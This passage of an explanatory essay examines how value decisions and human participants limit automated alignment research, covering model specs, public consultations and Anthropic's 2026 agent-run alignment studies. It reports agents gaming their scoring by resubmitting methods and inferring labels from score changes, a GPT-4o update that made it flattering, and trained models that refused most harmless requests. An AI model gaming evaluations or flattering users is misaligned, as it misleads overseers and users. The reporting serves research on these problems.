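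Adopting a specification doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec already prohibited. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

### A user's autonomy against the user's welfare

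Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* lists questions a developer faces, such as whether a model should tell children the truth about Santa and whether it should report wrongdoing to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A more common question is what to do when users ask for something that may be bad for them. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) described a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm, and told the model to follow instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

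Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a mild case from the latest Spec. A user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask.

Suppose researchers followed 100 such orders and found that a week later people regretted 40 of them and were glad of the other 60. A model that refused every order would have prevented 40 regrets and lost 60 treats. If preventing one regret is worth *w* treats, refusing is better than ordering when 40*w* is more than 60, which means when *w* is above 1.5. A larger experiment would measure the 40 and the 60 more precisely but would not measure *w*. Researchers could ask users for it, but the same user may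 give one answer when setting the rule on Monday and another when ordering on Friday, and the developer would have to choose which answer counts. Some people would also reject the whole calculation because they think adults are entitled to order a cake they will regret.

Experiments can still reduce the disagreement. If a single question prevented most of the regretted orders and hardly anyone minded it, people with very different values of *w* could accept OpenAI's compromise. Experiments help less when no such easy compromise exists, as when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. Under its constitution, Claude should then weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Data on injuries would help Anthropic see how much harm this choice allows, but someone who thought autonomy mattered less could accept the same data and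 choose differently.

### Public exercises

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model on the result.

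About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Models trained on the two texts performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human evaluators found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

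*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to majority rule. Huang and colleagues partly guarded against that. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns, and they favoured statements with support in every group, scoring each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. For example, if one of two groups contains 80% of voters, a statement supported by 90% of that group and 30% of the other has 78% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 75% support in both groups has slightly less support overall but scores 0.56. This method does not protect a minority too scattered to form its own group.

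Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public one. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, about four and a half months after publishing the first results, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights.

In OpenAI's largest exercise, people reacted to answers instead of proposing principles. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

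People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement between the ranking model and people is weaker evidence that people support the Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would test this, and would need no further participants. If it still agreed with people nearly as often, most of the agreement would be due to that training.

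Researchers turned the gaps into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. Reviewers weighed public preferences against other considerations, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow manipulation on a massive scale. They adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that nobody can override. The researchers did not show participants the final proposals to check that the proposals reflected what participants meant.

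OpenAI credited the exercise with several improvements in the Spec of September 12, 2025, which came 16 days after it published the results. The prompts drew on the version of the Spec that OpenAI published on February 12. If the survey work began then, the process took about seven months from question to adopted change.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants in the same survey had rated or written for 986 prompts (*CoVal*, 2026). The criteria show the reasons for people's rankings, and they often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the model to explain the Islamic context.

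The researchers score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating (from −10 to 10) times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore counts as much as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. With a square root, the shared criterion would count twice as much, and data on preferences cannot determine which root is fairer.

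Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on new responses with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. Participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. OpenAI presents CoVal as a tool for examining disagreement and model behaviour, and says the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own.

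### What AI can contribute

AI is good at finding questions that a specification leaves open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had a model write more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values, such as a business request that sets profit against fairness. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

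Companies may want different things, so differences between their models don't prove that any specification is faulty. The researchers therefore also checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times more common on the requests where the twelve models disagreed most. Some of these cases exposed contradictory principles, and others exposed ambiguous wording. The models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests that the Spec's text was often unclear.

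This creates work for people as well as saving it. If each member of a 12-person panel spent one minute on each of the 70,000 cases, the panel would need 14,000 hours in total. Agents could sort the cases into far fewer underlying conflicts and draft alternative rules for each conflict. But people would need to check the sorting, because two cases that an agent groups together may differ in a way that matters to people.

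OpenAI's survey team tried two ways of drafting changes to the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed the changes. OpenAI found that the automated approach could not reliably reproduce the researcher's creative reasoning. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated approach missed this. However, the researcher's approach would not work well with many more participants.

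AI can also help people find a position they share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested a mediation system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used a voting rule to pick the winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

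In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The human mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional. A group that supports a statement may also still disagree about what a model should do in a particular case, since a statement can win broad support by avoiding the hardest part of the question. Still, the system could shorten a consultation considerably, because it can mediate for hundreds of groups at once.

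Other researchers have used predictions to stand in for people during part of a deliberation. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues surveyed people about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. A language model wrote statements and predicted how much each person would agree with them, and the system then chose five statements to represent the whole group. Of 100 participants, 93 said the set represented them mostly or perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues went further in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuning models to take a person's place in a discussion aimed at consensus. They defined success as reaching the same outcome the person would have reached.

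Models have tracked changes of mind poorly in controlled discussions, so a fully simulated assembly would be weak evidence of what a real one would conclude. Even a perfect simulation would not settle whether reaching the same outcome is enough.

### Prediction and authority

One side of this dispute treats values as facts about people. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want. This may be hard to find out, but a good enough model of the person could in principle predict it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) similarly proposed that a powerful AI system act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree.

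Supporters of this view can argue that asking people often works badly. Participants in OpenAI's survey judged each response separately and, as OpenAI notes, could rank erotica without considering children's safety. A model that correctly predicted what participants would think after an hour's thought might serve them better than the view they reach in five minutes. Consultation also already depends on prediction, because a thousand participants stand in for hundreds of millions of users who were not asked.

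Medicine has a similar problem with patients who can't speak for themselves. In a 2006 review, Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues (2024) propose a language model trained on a patient's own writing to help with such decisions. If it were right 85% of the time, relying on surrogates instead would leave more patients with treatment they did not want. The analogy is limited because doctors may not use a prediction to overrule a patient who is awake and competent, and most people who use AI models can be asked what they want.

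The other side holds that consent is something a person does, so better prediction does not bring a developer any closer to having permission. Ronald Dworkin, criticising the use of imagined agreements in political philosophy, wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A bank that correctly predicts a customer would accept a loan still can't charge interest until the customer accepts it.

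Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) offers a political version of the argument. People who disagree about justice still have to live under the same rules, and giving each of them an equal say treats them as capable of judging for themselves. A perfect forecast of a vote might produce the rule that the vote would have produced, but it would not let people hear each other's reasons, object to the question, or organise to reverse the result next time.

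Real participation rarely gives people much influence over the result either, as defenders of prediction can point out. A single vote almost never changes a result, and the participants in OpenAI's survey had no vote on the final text. This is a fair criticism of the survey but a poor argument against participation, because citizens can also contest a decision that their own votes did not change. People whose views a company has merely predicted have no recognised way to object that the prediction is wrong.

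Asking what people would endorse on reflection may also fail to produce a single answer. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed would change a person, and that the order of their experiences could affect what they ended up wanting. Several equally well-informed versions of the same person might therefore disagree. Habermas insisted that people settle common norms through real argument with one another, which no individual can carry out alone. A developer could simulate the argument many times, but if 60 of 100 simulated assemblies chose one rule and 40 chose another, someone would still have to decide whether 60 was enough.

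Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) starts from the same disagreement. He argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of trying to identify the one true moral theory. Prediction can help find candidates for such principles. The two sides disagree about whether people must then actually endorse them.

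Whether predictions can replace participants therefore depends on the purpose of the consultation. If a developer wants evidence about what people like and keeps the decision for itself, accurate predictions can replace the participants, who had no authority over the decision anyway. Most exercises so far have been of this kind. If the purpose is to give the public a share in the decision, people have to take part, however accurate the predictions are. OpenAI says that increasing legitimacy was a key goal of its survey, and worries that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough of it. Asking participants to approve or reject the final proposals would have served that goal better than a more accurate ranking model.

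Under OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model should help users reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI applies the same rule to its own instructions, including those in the Spec. An AI agent doing alignment research might correctly predict how OpenAI would resolve a gap in the Spec, but it should present that prediction as a proposal and not act as though OpenAI had agreed.

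### How much these decisions slow research

Each decision about a rule governs many answers, so developers need to make relatively few. If a company's models handle a billion conversations a day and a rule matters in one of every 10,000, a single decision affects 100,000 conversations a day. Most alignment projects also need no new decision. Only a team that has to choose between rules must wait for one, while a team testing whether a model follows an existing rule can work as fast as its agents do.

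New capabilities and new kinds of use keep raising new questions, however, as OpenAI's updates since September 2025 show.

| Date of Model Spec | Main additions |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents that take actions; new levels of authority; changes from the public survey |
| October 27, 2025 | Responses to signs of delusion and mania; discouraging emotional reliance on the model |
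| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Relationships with teenage users; false premises; the model's capabilities and limits |
| October 29, 2026 | Five values; use of memory and personal context; support for human oversight |

A company can make such decisions in weeks when it consults only its own staff and chosen experts. It can also release or update a product before publishing the related rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and published its principles for agents about eight weeks later. On October 3, it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, with guidance from mental health experts, and it expanded the Spec's section on mental health 24 days later. OpenAI may have settled the rules internally before publishing them, so these gaps don't measure how long the decisions took.

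Disagreement can keep a question open much longer. In its first draft of the Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI raised the possibility of allowing sexually explicit content. Fifteen months later, survey participants still disagreed with the Spec on sexual content, among other subjects, and having agents draft more versions of the rule would not have narrowed the disagreement.

Public consultation would seriously delay releases if developers had to finish a round before each one. The recent median time between new leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index is seven weeks, so about four models would take the lead during a seven-month consultation. A standing panel could respond faster because it would not have to recruit people and explain the task each time. For OpenAI's follow-up study, 685 of the roughly 1,000 original participants returned, which suggests that enough people would keep taking part.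 But regular members would become more familiar with AI than the public they represent, so the developer would need to replace some of them regularly.

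## Reports from automated alignment research

Anthropic published two studies in April and August 2026 in which AI agents worked for days at a time, devising alignment methods, training models with them and reading the scores. The agents never had to wait for a person to judge the results, because the researchers had picked problems that already had known answers or a program that could grade answers.

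### Training a strong model with a weak one

If AI systems become more capable than people, people may have to train them with labels that are often wrong. Researchers can imitate this by having a small model label the training data for a larger one and checking how far the larger model outgrows its teacher's mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student's main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

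PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, these scores correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, including computing. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the others' findings and code. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, identified which examples the student represented as similar and trained the student mainly on those where the teacher's labels fitted that pattern.

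The 0.97 result is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They could try many random starting points and keep the luckiest. They also discovered that they could find a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

The methods did not always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The score rose by half a point, which could be noise.

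This study relied on human judgments collected earlier. For training and part of the testing, the "correct" choices between replies came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, public datasets in which people rated or compared model outputs. The teacher, a small model, stood in for a human supervisor as a crude simulated labeller. Nobody checked whether a model that small makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. If its mistakes are scattered but people share a preference for longer replies, a method that discards labels that look out of place could remove the teacher's mistakes and keep the human ones. Researchers could test this with existing human labels on questions that have known answers, so the test might not need new participants.

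### Ten failures with existing tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give three reasons for choosing the task in the August study. Public benchmarks already existed for many alignment failures, so agents could measure their own success, which is hard to do in scalable oversight. Researchers' limited time was holding the work back. The work was also fairly safe to automate, because success was measured with a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. The results therefore apply to concerns for which someone has already built a test.

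Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before training anything, an agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. Another model checked that the code matched the paper, used no benchmark data and did not copy answers from a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

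A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40% overall, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

| Failure | Gap closed by best method | Human ideas tested | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
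|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | – | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – | – |
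| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the truth) | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did well on nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and another grades what happens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the provoking model and the grader.

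These checks make it unlikely that the agents merely learned the benchmarks' quirks, but the gains among the top-ranked methods may matter less than they seem to. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, one of the lowest-ranked methods scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. Most of the later gains in benchmark score did not make the model noticeably safer in conversation.

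The claim that the methods preserved general ability is also slightly overstated. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers accepted the methods because the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points. But drops in all ten cases would be unlikely if the methods did not harm this ability, even though the cases shared test questions and some models.

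A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that more determined cheating could be harder to catch. They also note that benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, was trained on more than 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly 600 times as many. This is only weak evidence that developers may need far fewer human labels, because Meta used its labels to train for much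 more than avoiding ten failures, and the early Opus had already had some alignment training. The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that the dataset is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production alignment procedure.

### The 28 human researchers

The August study recruited 28 researchers through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert workers. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down each training method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. These ideas were part of the study's data, so the researchers were human participants in the ordinary sense. But they took part only to provide a baseline for the agents, whose search would have worked without them. The April study reports no recruited participants, only the two authors who set its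 baseline.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The score was a geometric mean, so a promising idea scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

The agents also had many more attempts, with 163 on deception against six human ideas. If both groups' scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 163 would still be about 1.4 standard deviations above the best of six. Anthropic's chart for deception compares the agents' best methods, at 85%, with the average human idea, at 20%. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

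Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In one test, five agents that each started from a different human idea explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In April, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague suggestion had helped considerably. The later agents may have needed less help because they were more capable, or because they started with a thorough literature survey.

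Writing about the April study in his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called proposing directions the only meaningful role left to people. Judging by the August evidence, agents may not need people even to propose directions on problems of this kind. But people had also chosen the problems and decided what counted as success, and without those decisions the agents would have had nothing to optimise.

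Even in a study designed to need no human verdicts, the human comparison may have cost more than the models that did the research. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid, the 30 human ideas could have cost up to $36,000. At roughly $4 per agent-hour, model use for the ten main runs would have cost at most $9,600, not counting graphics processor rental. Chen and colleagues do not say how long it took to recruit the researchers.

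Both studies are good evidence that agents can do a lot of alignment work without human participants. They do not show how fast agents could finish a project whose result depends on how people respond, because neither set of agents worked on one.

### Earlier human labels

Several of the August benchmarks rest on judgments that people had made years before:

- One sycophancy test uses disputes from a Reddit forum where members had voted on who was in the wrong.
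- RAGTruth, used for hallucination, depends on annotators who marked the claims in model outputs that a source did not support.
- Tensor Trust took its prompt-injection attacks from the players of an online game.
- The unseen test for concealing uncertainty uses science questions that crowdworkers wrote.

Other benchmarks relied less on human labellers. MACHIAVELLI, used to test for power seeking and reward hacking, takes its scenes from text adventures that people wrote, but a language model labelled the harmful choices. One privacy test checks whether the model can recognise what the European Union's data protection law prohibits. Legislators made the value judgment behind that test, and they have an authority that a panel of labellers would lack.

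An objective benchmark can therefore still contain fallible human judgment. Reusing that judgment takes no extra time, so the agents could test more than 1,600 methods without asking anyone. But they also inherit the original labellers' errors, which better optimisation will not remove.

Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to check whether the labels were accurate and the test provoked the intended behaviour. There were four to six tests for each of ten failures, so they would have read 2,000 to 3,000 items if each test needed its own check. At a minute each, the reading would take 33 to 50 hours, a small amount of time for tests that agents can use indefinitely.

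But benchmarks don't stay useful indefinitely. The researchers excluded any test on which the untrained model already scored 90% or more, since it left too little room for improvement, and they say benchmarks need new curation as models become more capable. Agents may be able to write harder versions of a mathematics test by themselves, but a test of whether people find an answer misleading needs new human judgments once the answers change.

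### How companies measure their own automation

Capability research also needs people, such as the specialists who write training problems, but AI companies' figures suggest that agents are taking over much of the daily work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. The share was above 90% when it included work in which Claude did large parts under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

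According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the 26% figure on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's models made the ratings, according to its post on measuring the pace of AI development. The figure does not separate capability work from safety work, and a 26% share does not mean that research went 26% faster.

In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the part driven by AI. If both figures use the same categories, safety computing was about twice as likely as other computing to be part of AI-driven work. This would count against the idea that safety research is harder to automate than other AI research.

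It may also result from how "AI-driven" is defined. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same spending as going toward safety monitoring. Using models to monitor other models is AI-driven almost by definition, and doing more of it is not the same as automating research. One week of computing is also weak evidence about studies that use very little computing and are mostly spent waiting for people.

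OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines such an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

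Each company measured itself using its own definitions, and both have commercial reasons to want their models to look productive. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, but these figures predate that. The figures are better evidence that automation is growing quickly inside each company than of how the two compare.

The human work in these reports is giving directions, stepping in when an agent gets stuck and reviewing results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. This work slows alignment research too, so it can't explain a difference between the two fields. An alignment project that needs human participants also has to wait for them.

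### Other explanations of the main limit

Bowkis and colleagues think the main obstacle to automating alignment research is tasks that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, or combining many results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Many others who expect automation to be difficult also see the main obstacle as something other than the need for human participants or value judgments.

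Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to one in five. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make shared errors more of a problem, because copies of the same model have the same training data and reason in similar ways. Training agents to win human approval will also tend to preserve the errors that reviewers miss.

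If Bowkis and colleagues are right, asking more people for their opinion will not help much, since approval is not evidence of correctness on these tasks. Testing the remedies would still require participants. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on questions that experts can settle and laypeople cannot, to see which kinds of help improve the laypeople's judgments. A laboratory would need those results before relying on a remedy, so waiting for participants could delay everything that follows, even if their time is a tiny part of the total work. Value judgments play a smaller part in this account. Whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals is a question of fact, although someone would still have to decide how small the risk must be before release.

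In the essay on automating alignment research discussed at the beginning, Carlsmith separates empirical work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which people can check mostly by argument. He expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate. Both Anthropic studies are empirical, and research with human participants usually is too, so waiting for participants adds a separate delay to work that Carlsmith considers easier to evaluate. Decisions about values are closer to conceptual work, but someone with authority still has to make them.

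Turning a vague concern into a question precise enough to test may take longer than answering it. Wen and colleagues hold a version of this view. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare.

An experiment in the August study shows how hard it is to be precise enough. Three teams of agents each tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, but each team could see its score on only one benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark and, on average, barely changed the results on the others. Some of the methods just taught the model to refuse. In the worst case, it answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the researchers' minimum of 58%. Agents can measure how refusals trade off against safety, but somebody has to choose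 the minimum. A research team can make that choice in an afternoon, and probably should for most experiments.

Participants add more delay when the concern is about people. Researchers can make a question about emotional dependence on chatbots precise by choosing a questionnaire and a period of use, but they must then wait for that period to pass, as in the 28-day chatbot trial. If agents become good at writing precise questions, laboratories may have more studies of this kind waiting to run.

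Institutions may also lack the capacity to act on what agents find. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Alignment results could build up in a similar backlog if few people have the time to read them and the authority to change a training run. Faster experiments with participants would then mostly add to the backlog. But a laboratory that sets up ethics boards, participant panels and public consultations in advance removes part of this limit, because these are institutions too.

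Some experiments may also become slow even if they involve no people. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Clearer feedback was also capability research's main advantage in the ten-area forecast. If each of the 163 attempts on deception had taken three days, five agents working in parallel would have needed about 98 days to finish them. Waiting three weeks for participants would add modestly to that, but more processors could shorten the 98 days and not the wait.
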